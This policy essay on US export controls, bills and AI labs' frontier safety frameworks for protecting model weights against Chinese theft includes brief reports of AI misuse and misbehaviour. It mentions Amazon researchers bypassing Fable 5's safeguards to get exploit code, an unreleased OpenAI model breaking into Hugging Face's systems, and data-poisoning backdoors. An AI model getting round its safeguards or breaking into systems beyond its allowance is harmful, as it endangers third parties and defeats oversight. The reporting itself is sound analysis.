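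Chips were again the main subject when Congress turned to the act for fiscal 2027, which had not passed by 1 December 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan push to attach chip restrictions, including a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China or renting them remotely to Chinese users. The House leaders of both parties supported adding some form of restriction.

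### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The Trump administration's attitude to dangerous models changed in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) writes that Trump officials had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI and had engaged with the subject mainly by trying to override state safety laws.

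On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. It directs agencies to set up a framework under which a developer can give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. It also calls for a formal process, due in August, for judging what models can do in cyberattacks. Participation is voluntary. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that the order expressly rules out using the framework to require a licence or clearance for new models.

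The order mainly covers how models are released and who sees them first. Early access could help protect the US lead by giving American defenders time to use a new model before its release makes it available to Chinese hackers. But a voluntary preview does not protect the weights of unreleased models, which were the models that most worried The Cipher Brief's writer.

### The licence order for Mythos and Fable

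Ten days later the Commerce Department issued a binding order. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of its strongest model, Mythos 5, with safeguards meant to block cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had joined the company in attacking those safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. A person close to the company told Karen Freifeld of Reuters that the government had approved the release.

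Researchers at Amazon then found a way around the safeguards. According to Tom's Hardware, they got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon alerted the government. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had found only minor flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration believed Anthropic had failed to take the concern seriously.

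At 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It immediately required the company to have a licence to provide Mythos or Fable to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a source who said the company had 90 minutes to pull the newest model and had not previously been told of a national security threat.

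Lutnick relied on two legal powers. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department control emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation lets it demand a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence in China, Russia or certain other countries. Mayer Brown's lawyers called this use of the powers unprecedented, because the department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology and had long held that using software remotely, without receiving it, is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority.

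If courts accepted the department's new reading, the same power could cover distillation by foreign customers. It would do little to stop spies from copying the weights, because that is already illegal.

Lutnick lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June he allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff, and exempted Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list had around 100 organisations, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls altogether. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier, a filter that checks requests, to block the technique that Amazon had found. The company had also agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity, according to a Reuters report in LB.ua's *США скасували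 обмеження щодо доступу для іноземців до найпотужніших ШІ-моделей компанії Anthropic* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

### Whether danger or the lead drove the order

The wording of Lutnick's letter to Anthropic is weak evidence that he was worried about China. The letter referred to the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report on the same letter, also in The Straits Times, says he gave no basis for the restrictions. The two accounts are compatible, because Lutnick named a risk but gave no facts to support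 it. The regulation he used requires him to name that risk, so any letter under it would have mentioned foreign military intelligence.

Each side's actions are better evidence of the order's purpose. The order came after someone found a way round Fable's safeguards, and it covered only Fable and the model underneath it. Anthropic's other models stayed on sale, although a Chinese competitor could have learned from those too. The remedy was a better filter and a promise to keep looking for problems. The filter makes it harder to use Fable for hacking but leaves almost everything else that a rival would want from the model. If Lutnick had been trying to keep a valuable model out of Chinese hands, blocking one way round the safeguards would not have satisfied him.

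The published parts of his letters also do not deal with how Anthropic stores its weights. The order's ban on foreign employees, the part that most resembled a lockdown, lasted two weeks. Hendrycks and colleagues had warned that American laboratories depend heavily on foreign researchers, and the government gave way on foreign employees before it restored public access to Fable.

Some evidence points the other way. An account on the website of Rep. Liccardo's office says that in the weeks before the order, officials had grown concerned that Anthropic had given a South Korean telecommunications company access to Mythos. That would fit a fear that the model might leak through a third country. However, Anthropic told a reporter that the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company, and that it bars anyone in China from using its products.

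The government and Anthropic were also already on bad terms. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. No official has given this dispute as a reason for the order. It can't be the whole explanation, because the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of approved partners (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). However, Anthropic was threatened with criminal penalties, while OpenAI received only a request.

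The order was most likely a response to the model's dangers, including the risk that a rival state would use it to attack American computers. That concern is narrower than the argument for preserving the US lead, which also applies to harmless models. Lutnick mentioned leadership only when he lifted the controls, saying that approving Fable would "strengthen America's leadership in AI".

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House made a similar argument in a letter to Lutnick on 18 June. They asked for the factual basis of the order and whether other models, including open ones, had the same abilities. The letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), treats sudden restrictions as a possible threat to American competitiveness. If the US lead depends on customers, revenue and widespread use, switching off the best American model for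 18 days damages that lead.

### Bills and state laws

The bills that deal with weights most directly are mainly about safety. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) calls a major federal proposal on frontier AI. Roll Call, describing what appears to be the same draft, reports that developers would have to explain how they handle cybersecurity for unpublished weights. Independent organisations licensed through CAISI would check large developers twice a year, and violations of the safety requirements could cost up to $1 million a day. Of all the federal proposals, this comes closest to an independently checked duty to protect weights. Bullock thinks it is the best federal safety framework so far but would do net harm as written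 because it overrides so many state laws.

The two also worked on the FRONTIER Act. The July text, Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists stealing a frontier model's weights, or accessing or changing them without permission, as a "critical safety incident", alongside losing control of a model. The definition doesn't depend on who the thief is or whether the stolen model could hurt anyone, so it would cover a purely commercial theft by a Chinese company. Reports of such thefts could help the argument from the lead a lot, because there are few reliable figures on theft. In November Trahan was rewriting the bill to expand incident reporting, and Obernolte had not signed on to the changes.

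Cybersecurity Dive describes a House AI bill that would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examine the security measures that protect model weights. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* describes an April bill on distillation that could lead to sanctions on the Chinese companies responsible.

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. It would require developers to give the NSA access to a powerful model before release, along with information about its training and safety tests. The NSA would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The company could generally release the model only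 after carrying out the agency's recommendations. MeriTalk's detailed account of the bill mentions no duty to protect model weights. The review would start when a company wanted to release a model, so a company that used its best system only in-house might never face a review, even if China badly wanted that system.

None of these bills had become law by December 2026. Any that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both houses.

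States have gone further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they secure unreleased weights against theft by outsiders or their own staff. Although the law's purpose is to prevent catastrophes, it puts a firmer legal duty on American laboratories to guard their weights than any federal measure arising from the race with China. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that nearly all of them require security measures such as protecting weights from unauthorised access.

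### Rhetoric and practice

| Federal measure | What it would protect | Stated reason | Trigger | Binding on laboratories? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review Commission's advice, November 2024 | Nothing specific; it would fund a race | The lead | None | No |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Closed weights sent abroad | Foreign military use and danger | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Yes on paper, but the government dropped it |
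| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | "AI innovations" in general | The lead | None | No |
| Defence act for 2026, Section 1513 | AI the Pentagon acquires, including weights and methods | Risk to the Pentagon | A Pentagon contract | Contractors only |
| Executive order, 2 June 2026 | The public, through early government access to models | Danger, mainly cyberattacks | A powerful new model | No |
| Licence order, 12 June 2026 | Access to Mythos and Fable | Use by foreign military intelligence | A letter from Commerce, after the safeguard bypass | Anthropic, for 18 days |
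| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Unpublished weights | Mainly catastrophic risk | Being a frontier developer | If passed |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Weights, through incident reports | Mainly catastrophic risk | Theft, tampering or unauthorised access | If passed |
| American AI Security Act, November 2026 | The public, through NSA review | Danger | A planned release | If passed |

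Officials usually cite the US lead over China when they give advice, and cite danger or the Pentagon's own needs when they want to make a company do something. No federal measure so far requires a laboratory to secure a model just because China would gain from having it.

Part of the explanation may be that a legislator can define a dangerous ability, such as helping to make a biological weapon, and ask an agency to test for it. A legal test for whatever might help a Chinese competitor is much harder to write, because it could cover a large share of what a software company knows. Officials may also assume that companies will guard valuable property without being told to, which is only partly true because a company that loses its model weights bears its own losses but not the country's.

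The gap is clearest for algorithmic secrets, which Aschenbrenner wanted protected first. The diffusion rule, the FRONTIER Act and the published accounts of the Great American AI Act are about weights. Only Section 1513 names methods, and only for systems that the Pentagon acquires. The questions in Khanna's letter suggest that Congress doesn't know much about the current state of security.

Washington has put far more effort into controlling chip exports than into securing laboratories, which suggests that many officials think the lead depends more on computing power than on secrets. It has applied those controls unevenly. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, and by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records released by the Republican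 chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. Still, the department had been willing to let China buy the hardware it would need to run a stolen model, a month before it shut down Fable over one safeguard bypass.

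## Protecting models by their value or by their danger

Like the federal government, the leading AI laboratories base their firmest security promises on how dangerous a model is. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety policy that lists dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and describes the safeguards the company will add once a model has one of them. The point at which a model gains such an ability is a hazard threshold, and setting security by these thresholds is protection by hazard. Preserving the US lead over China instead requires protection by value, which means guarding an asset according to what China would gain by stealing it.

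### The case for letting danger decide

Security takes money, computing power and, above all, researchers' time, because limits on who may read documents or run models slow their work. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of the AI model host Hugging Face, and OpenAI responded by tightening security in its research clusters. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the new measures caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone takes about a fifth as much computing power as the monitored models use. OpenAI mainly wanted to stop its models from breaking out, but some of the measures, such as removing unneeded access rights and collecting better logs, would also hinder a spy.

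A laboratory that applied strict security to everything could therefore lose part of the lead it was trying to protect. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner gives the example of measures that slow a laboratory by 10%. Over a year, it would lose about five weeks of progress, compared with a lead of around six months. He thinks this delay is clearly worth accepting, because a laboratory is better off keeping 90% of its speed as an advantage than having everything stolen. But few thefts would be that complete. If stealing an ordinary coding model gained China only three weeks, preventing the theft would not justify five weeks of delay.

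The damage from a dangerous model can also be permanent. A company that loses a valuable but harmless model can release a better one a few months later, but a better model would not undo the deaths if terrorists used a stolen one to start an epidemic. A laboratory with a limited number of security engineers should therefore assign them to protect the models whose theft would do lasting harm. This is what Google DeepMind (2025) means by addressing risks in proportion to their severity.

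Other countries could also follow a rule based on danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) called for risk rules that are "proportional, iterative, and exportable". A Chinese laboratory could adopt the same thresholds because it has its own reasons to keep biological weapons away from terrorists, but it has no reason to help preserve America's lead.

A company also has less reason of its own to prevent harm that would fall mostly on strangers, so a public safety policy is most useful against such harm.

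### How the three companies set their thresholds

Anthropic describes its original 2023 policy as a set of if-then commitments. If a model passed a certain level of ability, the company should add stricter safeguards, for example against misuse and theft of the weights. All three companies still use some version of this idea, but they promise different levels of security.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model that could help people with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections, which include filters, access controls and security measures. The next threshold is a model that could replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new weapon. For such a model, Anthropic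 recommends that the industry adopt security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, but commits itself only to protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use.

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic had committed to pausing development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped that commitment, arguing that some promises make sense only if competitors match them. It did not lower any of its existing protections.

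OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three abilities: making biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and improving AI itself. A model that reaches High requires a long list of security controls, including strict limits on access, several layers of defence, round-the-clock monitoring and outside audits. If a model reached Critical, OpenAI said it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The framework doesn't use RAND's levels. OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

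Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends one of RAND's security levels for each capability threshold. For models that could cause severe harm through weapons, hacking or large-scale manipulation, it recommends "Security Level 2+", which is SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, notes that this standard is higher than before. Google DeepMind reserves SL3 and SL4 for models that greatly speed up or automate AI research.

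| What the model can do | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with limited skills or resources make biological or chemical weapons | ASL-3 protections | High: listed security controls | SL2+ |
| Help experts develop new weapons of this kind | At least ASL-3 protections; about SL4 recommended for the industry | Critical: halt until safeguards are specified | No separate threshold |
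| Carry out or greatly assist major cyberattacks | No threshold | High: listed controls. Critical: halt | SL2+ |
| Greatly speed up AI research | Same threshold as full automation, if progress doubles | High: listed controls | SL3 |
| Automate AI research | Security research and extensive logging; about SL4 recommended for the industry | Critical: halt until safeguards are specified | SL4, if the whole field adopts it |

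Even at the most dangerous thresholds, none of the three companies promises SL5, the level meant to stop a top-priority operation by a state such as China. Anthropic's list also has no threshold for hacking, although the Commerce Department restricted Mythos and Fable in June 2026 because of their hacking ability.

### Where value and competition come in

The frameworks mention competition between countries in a few places. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers fields where fast progress could cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power", such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. This concern is close to Aschenbrenner's, but Anthropic treats a sudden shift in power as dangerous whichever country gains from it, and doesn't say that a laboratory should protect its models to keep America ahead.

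Anthropic recommends that security for automated research defend against the strongest attackers outside a credible, industry-wide safety regime. If a Chinese laboratory joined such a regime and kept to it, American companies in the regime would no longer need to guard their weights against that laboratory. If the aim were to protect models for their value, they would still need to, because a careful Chinese competitor could use a stolen model to catch up just as well as a careless one.

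In their publications, the companies mention commercial value mostly as a reason for secrecy. Anthropic and OpenAI both reserve the right to leave out parts of their safety reports to protect intellectual property. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage, which might cover a disastrous theft of trade secrets. But OpenAI tracks a model's ability only if the harm it could cause is also measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A gradual loss of customers to a Chinese company would probably not meet those criteria.

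The drawbacks of security are a much more common theme, especially at Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that is very good at hacking. But it expects defenders to automate their own work and society to adapt after a theft, so it thinks higher security would probably not justify "the resulting costs to innovation". It also says its recommendations will work only if the entire field follows them.

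Aschenbrenner argues that a company that accepts a 10% slowdown to improve security may lose customers to American competitors that don't, even though the country would be better off if every company accepted it. China also needs to break into only one of several companies with similar models, so strong security at one laboratory does less to protect the US lead if the others are poorly secured.

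Anthropic promises to delay development if it has, or will imminently have, a model that can automate AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would wait until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. This gives even a company that cares only about safety a reason to protect its lead. If a competitor stole the model, two organisations would have the dangerous system and Anthropic would no longer be bound to wait.

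Two older changes to Anthropic's policy show how much less a threat can matter to a company that considers only catastrophe. In October 2024 it dropped a commitment to protect its less capable models against distillation, because those models had not reached potentially harmful thresholds. In May 2025 it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand employees working for a foreign state. It reasoned that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, and that a way round the filters was more likely to cause this than a theft. That makes sense for stopping amateurs from making weapons, but a Chinese agent on the staff is one of the likeliest ways for the US to lose its lead. Distillation by Chinese firms is also what the laboratories now complain about most.

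### Protecting an asset by what China would gain

Aschenbrenner never stated protection by value as a formal rule, but his reasons for guarding training methods years before guarding weights imply one. A laboratory following him would ask how far an asset would advance a Chinese developer, and how soon that developer would have something equally good without it. An asset that gives a modest advantage for three years may deserve more protection than one that gives a large advantage for three weeks.

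The laboratory would then compare this gain with what it would have to give up to prevent it. Suppose a theft would bring China five months closer, and better security would cut the chance of theft from 40% to 20%. On average the security would save one month of the lead (20% of five months), so it would be worth adopting if it delayed American work by less than a month. The figures are invented, and real ones would be very uncertain, but the calculation shows why even a supporter of protection by value wouldn't protect everything.

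The rules also differ in which thieves a laboratory should defend against. Google DeepMind recommends only SL2+ for a model with dangerous biological knowledge, because the people such a model would help most probably couldn't break into a well-defended company. Somebody who wants to preserve the US lead has to assume that the thief is a Chinese intelligence service, which might defeat anything below SL5. So two people who agree that a laboratory should protect a model can still disagree widely about how much security it needs.

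### Five assets under the two rules

| Asset | Protection by hazard | Protection by value |
|---|---|---|
| A profitable coding model below every hazard threshold | Ordinary company security | Strong, while it is ahead of Chinese models |
| An unpublished training method | No threshold applies | Strong from the start, until Chinese laboratories find it themselves |
| An unreleased automated AI researcher | About SL4, or a halt to development | The strongest available |
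| An older model with dangerous biological knowledge | Enough to stop terrorists, for as long as it is dangerous | Little |
| A model that Chinese open-weight releases already match | Little, if they match its dangerous abilities too | Almost none |

Google DeepMind would consider a coding model below all its thresholds to pose an acceptable risk without further safeguards. It says its actual security may often exceed what its framework recommends, so the weights would still have some protection. But protecting models by their danger gives the company no reason to defend those weights against a state. Protecting them by their value does, because a Chinese firm could use the stolen model to undercut the American company until the next model came out. Fewer valuable coding models may stay below the thresholds in future, because a model that is very good at writing software also tends to be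 good at finding flaws in it, and so may cross a hacking threshold.

The two rules differ most on the training method. Protection by value would put it near the top of the list. Protection by hazard doesn't cover it, because all three companies define their thresholds by what a model can do, and a method can't do anything until someone trains a model with it. The method may still get some protection if it is stored on the same systems as a dangerous model.

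A supporter of protection by hazard could extend the rule to cover some methods. If a new technique let a small group cheaply train a model that could design a biological weapon, publishing the technique could be nearly as dangerous as publishing the model. This would be a sensible addition to the frameworks, but it would leave out most of what China wants. A technique that let ordinary training use 20% less computing power would save Chinese laboratories a lot of chips without bringing anyone much closer to a weapon.

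Both rules require very strong security for an automated AI researcher, though for different reasons. Google DeepMind fears that whoever has such a model and enough chips could quickly develop far more dangerous abilities. Aschenbrenner fears that China would use it to erase the American lead.

The two approaches differ more over models that fall just short of dramatically accelerating AI research. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that its threshold for dramatic acceleration would not be crossed if AI tools made research much faster than it would be without them, but other sources of progress slowed down and the overall pace stayed the same. Anthropic wants to detect the start of a runaway acceleration. But a Chinese laboratory that stole those tools could get enormous help with its own research. Protection by value would therefore require strong security well before Anthropic's threshold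 does.

Google DeepMind recommends SL3 once AI has greatly sped up AI research. It recommends no higher level, partly because it expects the speedup to come from models combined with the workflows around them, so stolen weights alone would be less useful. Anyone trying to keep China behind therefore has a reason to protect the workflows too.

A model that is two years out of date can still help someone make a biological weapon. China would gain very little from stealing it, because China has better models of its own and a state with weapons scientists has little need for a model that helps beginners. A laboratory that considered only the US lead might therefore move the old weights to cheaper, less secure storage, where terrorists could steal them. Protecting models according to their danger clearly works better here. It is also fairly cheap, since SL2+ security should be enough against most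 of the groups that would want such a model.

China gains almost nothing by stealing a model if a Chinese company has already published an equally good one, so preserving the US lead gives little reason to secure that model. Protecting models by their danger usually leads to a similar conclusion. Google DeepMind may recommend less security when public models have the same abilities and weaker protection, because a criminal could use those instead. OpenAI is stricter and would relax its safeguards only if this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, if it announced the change, and if it remained more protective than the developer of the matching model.

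Both rules depend on what "match" means. A Chinese model could have the same average score as an American one across a set of tests but be much worse at biology, in which case losing the American model would still be dangerous. If the two models do match in the relevant abilities, a Chinese company that publishes its model's weights effectively decides how much security the American model deserves.

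### How the 2026 models changed the disagreement

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its tests had not found even its most advanced models capable of posing severe risks in areas like biology or hacking. Securing models according to their danger therefore required little protection for the best American models, though any that were well ahead of China's would have needed a lot if they were secured according to their value. In August 2026 OpenAI recalled that it had been adding security controls in June 2025 as its models approached the High threshold for biology.

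The strongest models have since crossed several thresholds. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, the first model OpenAI has rated that high. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 has crossed CB-1, the company's threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons.

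The models that China would most like to steal are now usually dangerous as well, so a laboratory has to guard them whether it protects models by their value or by their danger. Anyone who wants Astra's weights protected no longer needs to decide whether preserving the US lead or preventing cyberattacks is the better reason.

Opus 5.5's threshold requires ASL-3 protections, which Anthropic did not design to stop spies on its own staff. Google DeepMind recommends only SL2+ for a model able to cause severe harm through hacking. SL2+ measures could keep out many criminals but still fail against Chinese intelligence.

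OpenAI's response to Astra shows how grading security by danger works within one company. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI began using stricter measures for more capable models during Astra's development, including better protection and encryption of weights. By mid-August it required its strictest security for work involving Astra or other hacking models. A team developing a valuable training method on a less capable model might not have to meet that standard. OpenAI could solve much of this problem by moving its most valuable methods into the strictest environment, but that would slow research on models that aren't dangerous.

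The two approaches also differ more as a model ages. Astra will lose much of its value to China once Chinese laboratories have something as good, which could happen within a year if the lead stays around six months, but it will still be able to attack unpatched computers. A policy based on danger would keep its weights secure until a public model was equally good at hacking, whereas a policy based only on the lead could stop protecting them as soon as China had its own equivalent, even a secret one.

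### Is value too vague a trigger?

A legal test for value is hard to write, and a company that adopts the rule voluntarily faces the same problem. Even the name of a good supplier would be of some use to a competitor, so the company could use the rule to justify locking up all its research. It could also call only a few items valuable and claim to have complied.

Some industries protect secrets according to their value. Aschenbrenner gives the example of firms that trade on financial markets by computer. People told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could make such a firm's advantage worthless, but the firms keep their secrets. He estimates that probably only dozens of people in a laboratory need to know the details of any one breakthrough, even if many more need the general idea. If he is right, a laboratory could monitor that small group closely without imposing the same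 scrutiny on the whole company. American law also protects trade secrets because of their economic value, if the owner took reasonable steps to keep them secret.

A laboratory could also use simple signs of value, giving extra protection to any model that clearly beats the best Chinese one, any method that saves more than a certain amount of computing power, and anything used in its best unreleased systems. Each sign would miss some cases, but staff could apply them without predicting the future of Chinese AI. Staff could also remove the protection when a Chinese laboratory published something equivalent.

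Hazard thresholds have also turned out to be vague. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April and again in July 2026, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Google DeepMind says its assessments will often involve some subjective judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, points out that the framework doesn't detail its tests. OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, then took more than three weeks to decide, despite having full access to the model.

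Still, danger and value are vague in different ways. Experts may argue about exactly when a model becomes able to help with a weapon, but they would agree that most software can't. Value has no such natural limit, so someone has to choose how many months of advantage, or how much saved computing power, is enough to justify protection. A company can at least make that choice and correct it later.

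This difficulty may explain why the Cipher Brief article, which bases its case mainly on the US lead over China, suggests modelling federal guidance for unreleased models on the safety guidelines for biological laboratories. Those guidelines set precautions according to how dangerous an organism is. They are a good example of clear official advice, but they would not cover the protection of an organism that was harmless but very valuable.

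### Do hazard tests come too late?

Supporters of protection by value reply that a laboratory following a hazard threshold acts too late. By the time a test shows that a model has become dangerous, the weights already exist and someone may be trying to steal them. Security that can stop a state takes years to build, as Aschenbrenner stressed.

OpenAI's experience with Astra supports him in part. The company's 2025 framework did not specify what security a Critical model would need, and OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after saying that Astra might have reached it, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework. It had worked out stronger security requirements for its research in the preceding weeks, and many tasks involving Astra remained paused until they could meet them. OpenAI was partly prepared, though, because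 it had begun some of the stricter measures earlier, while Astra was in development.

A well-designed hazard policy can give more warning than this. OpenAI's framework calls for work on safeguards as soon as a model appears likely to cross a threshold. For AI that improves itself, it also calls for significant progress on Critical-level security by the time a model reaches the High level. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" to let it react before a model becomes severely dangerous. Anthropic's plans for automated research include ambitious projects to find ways of stopping the world's best-resourced attackers.

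Whether such warnings come early enough depends on which security measures are needed. A few months may be enough to encrypt weights, cut the number of people with access and separate a research cluster from the internet, but it is not enough to develop new chips or rebuild a data centre. So the objection is weak when a threshold requires only SL2+ or SL3, but strong when it requires SL4 or the even higher level that might be needed to stop China's best spies.

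Protection by value can also come too late, if a laboratory waits for a model to become valuable before securing it. Aschenbrenner's call for an early start rested on a forecast of much more powerful models, and someone worried only about catastrophe could have drawn the same conclusion from the same forecast. For weights, the timing argument therefore supports planning ahead under either rule. It favours protection by value only for algorithmic secrets, which may never trigger a test of danger.

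If security isn't ready in time, a laboratory has to either stop work or continue with too little protection. OpenAI stopped some of its work for several weeks in 2026. Stopping for several years while engineers build a new kind of data centre would be far harder, and Anthropic has already withdrawn its unconditional promise to pause.

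## The case that the lead does not rest mainly on secrets

Securing AI laboratories can preserve the US lead only to the extent that the lead rests on things a spy can steal. Several researchers think it rests mostly on other things, though they disagree about what those are. They doubt that theft will decide which country leads, even though some of them want laboratories to be much more secure.

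### A race for reach

Lohn warned the congressional commission not to assume that China shares America's fixation on having the most advanced model. A company that gives away cheap, good-enough models to reach as many users as possible needs the newest American weights less than one trying to be the first to build artificial general intelligence.

The strategy seems to be winning Chinese companies many users but not much revenue. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model announced in June 2026, cost less than a tenth as much to run as Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* reports that in August, Chinese companies had built seven of the ten most heavily used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models. It also reports that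 closed models took 96% of customers' spending there in mid-2025.

Lohn also thinks that the Chinese government distrusts American technology. It blocks American AI services, although the American companies already refuse to serve China. By April 2026 China had not bought any of the advanced chips that Washington had agreed to sell it. Lohn suggests that Beijing may fear relying on a supplier who could cut it off in a crisis, and that it worries about hidden behaviour in foreign models. A stolen model might contain such behaviour too. Researchers have planted a secret trigger in a model by adding only 250 documents to its training data, and code that leaked from Anthropic in spring 2026 included a routine for poisoning models built to copy its product.

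So Lohn thinks China had limited reasons to steal AI until recently, and that this is changing mainly because of hacking. In 2025 the AI security company XBow topped a ranking of people and firms that find software flaws for rewards. A government that wants such abilities for its own hackers needs more than a cheap model that is good enough for office work. AI companies also hold lists of thousands of newly discovered flaws, which a spy would want even without the model that found them. Lohn's point that China would have to steal Mythos to find out what it could do applies to any model that a laboratory keeps in-house.

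People who share Aschenbrenner's fear of Chinese theft can also point to The Cipher Brief's scenario, in which Chinese companies distil a stolen model into cheaper ones and undercut American firms. This reply is only moderately strong for now, because Chinese companies can already distil American models by opening accounts, which is much easier than theft. If American laboratories manage to stop this kind of distillation, though, stealing the weights will become more attractive.

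The hawks therefore have the stronger argument about the future, and Lohn largely agrees with them. He told Congress to demand assurances that AI companies can protect their technology before giving them energy, money or relief from regulation. His account gives more reason to doubt that China will go to great lengths to obtain an ordinary chatbot than to doubt that it wants a model like Mythos.

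### How much China invents for itself

Toner told senators that Chinese AI scientists and engineers are "genuinely innovative" and that it would be a mistake to make policy as if Chinese advances rested solely on theft. If Chinese laboratories can discover the same methods themselves, secrecy only delays them until they make those discoveries.

There is good evidence that Chinese laboratories can develop new methods themselves. DeepSeek invented a way to reduce the memory a model needs while generating text, and a form of reinforcement learning that needs less computation. Chinese work made up 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021, while the American count fell from 64 to 46, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. Citations are an imperfect guide to what happens at leading laboratories, which publish little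 of their best work. In July 2026 Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, became the first Chinese model to top a widely watched coding leaderboard. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that some people took this as evidence that Chinese firms no longer simply copy.

Kimi K3 doesn't settle the matter, because its maker, Moonshot, is one of the companies that Anthropic accuses of misusing its models. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* presents the hawks' reply well. It accepts that much of China's progress is homegrown, but compares Chinese laboratories to a water-skier, who may briefly go faster than the boat without ever overtaking it. American companies now use more than half their computing power for reinforcement learning and related techniques. A Chinese company can train on the resulting models' answers and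 skip much of the trial and error.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. It cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the American advantage in computing power should by itself put the leading American laboratories about 13 months ahead, and that distillation cuts that lead roughly in half. This estimate rests on limited evidence, such as experiments in which DeepSeek distilled its own R1 model, but other researchers have reached similar figures.

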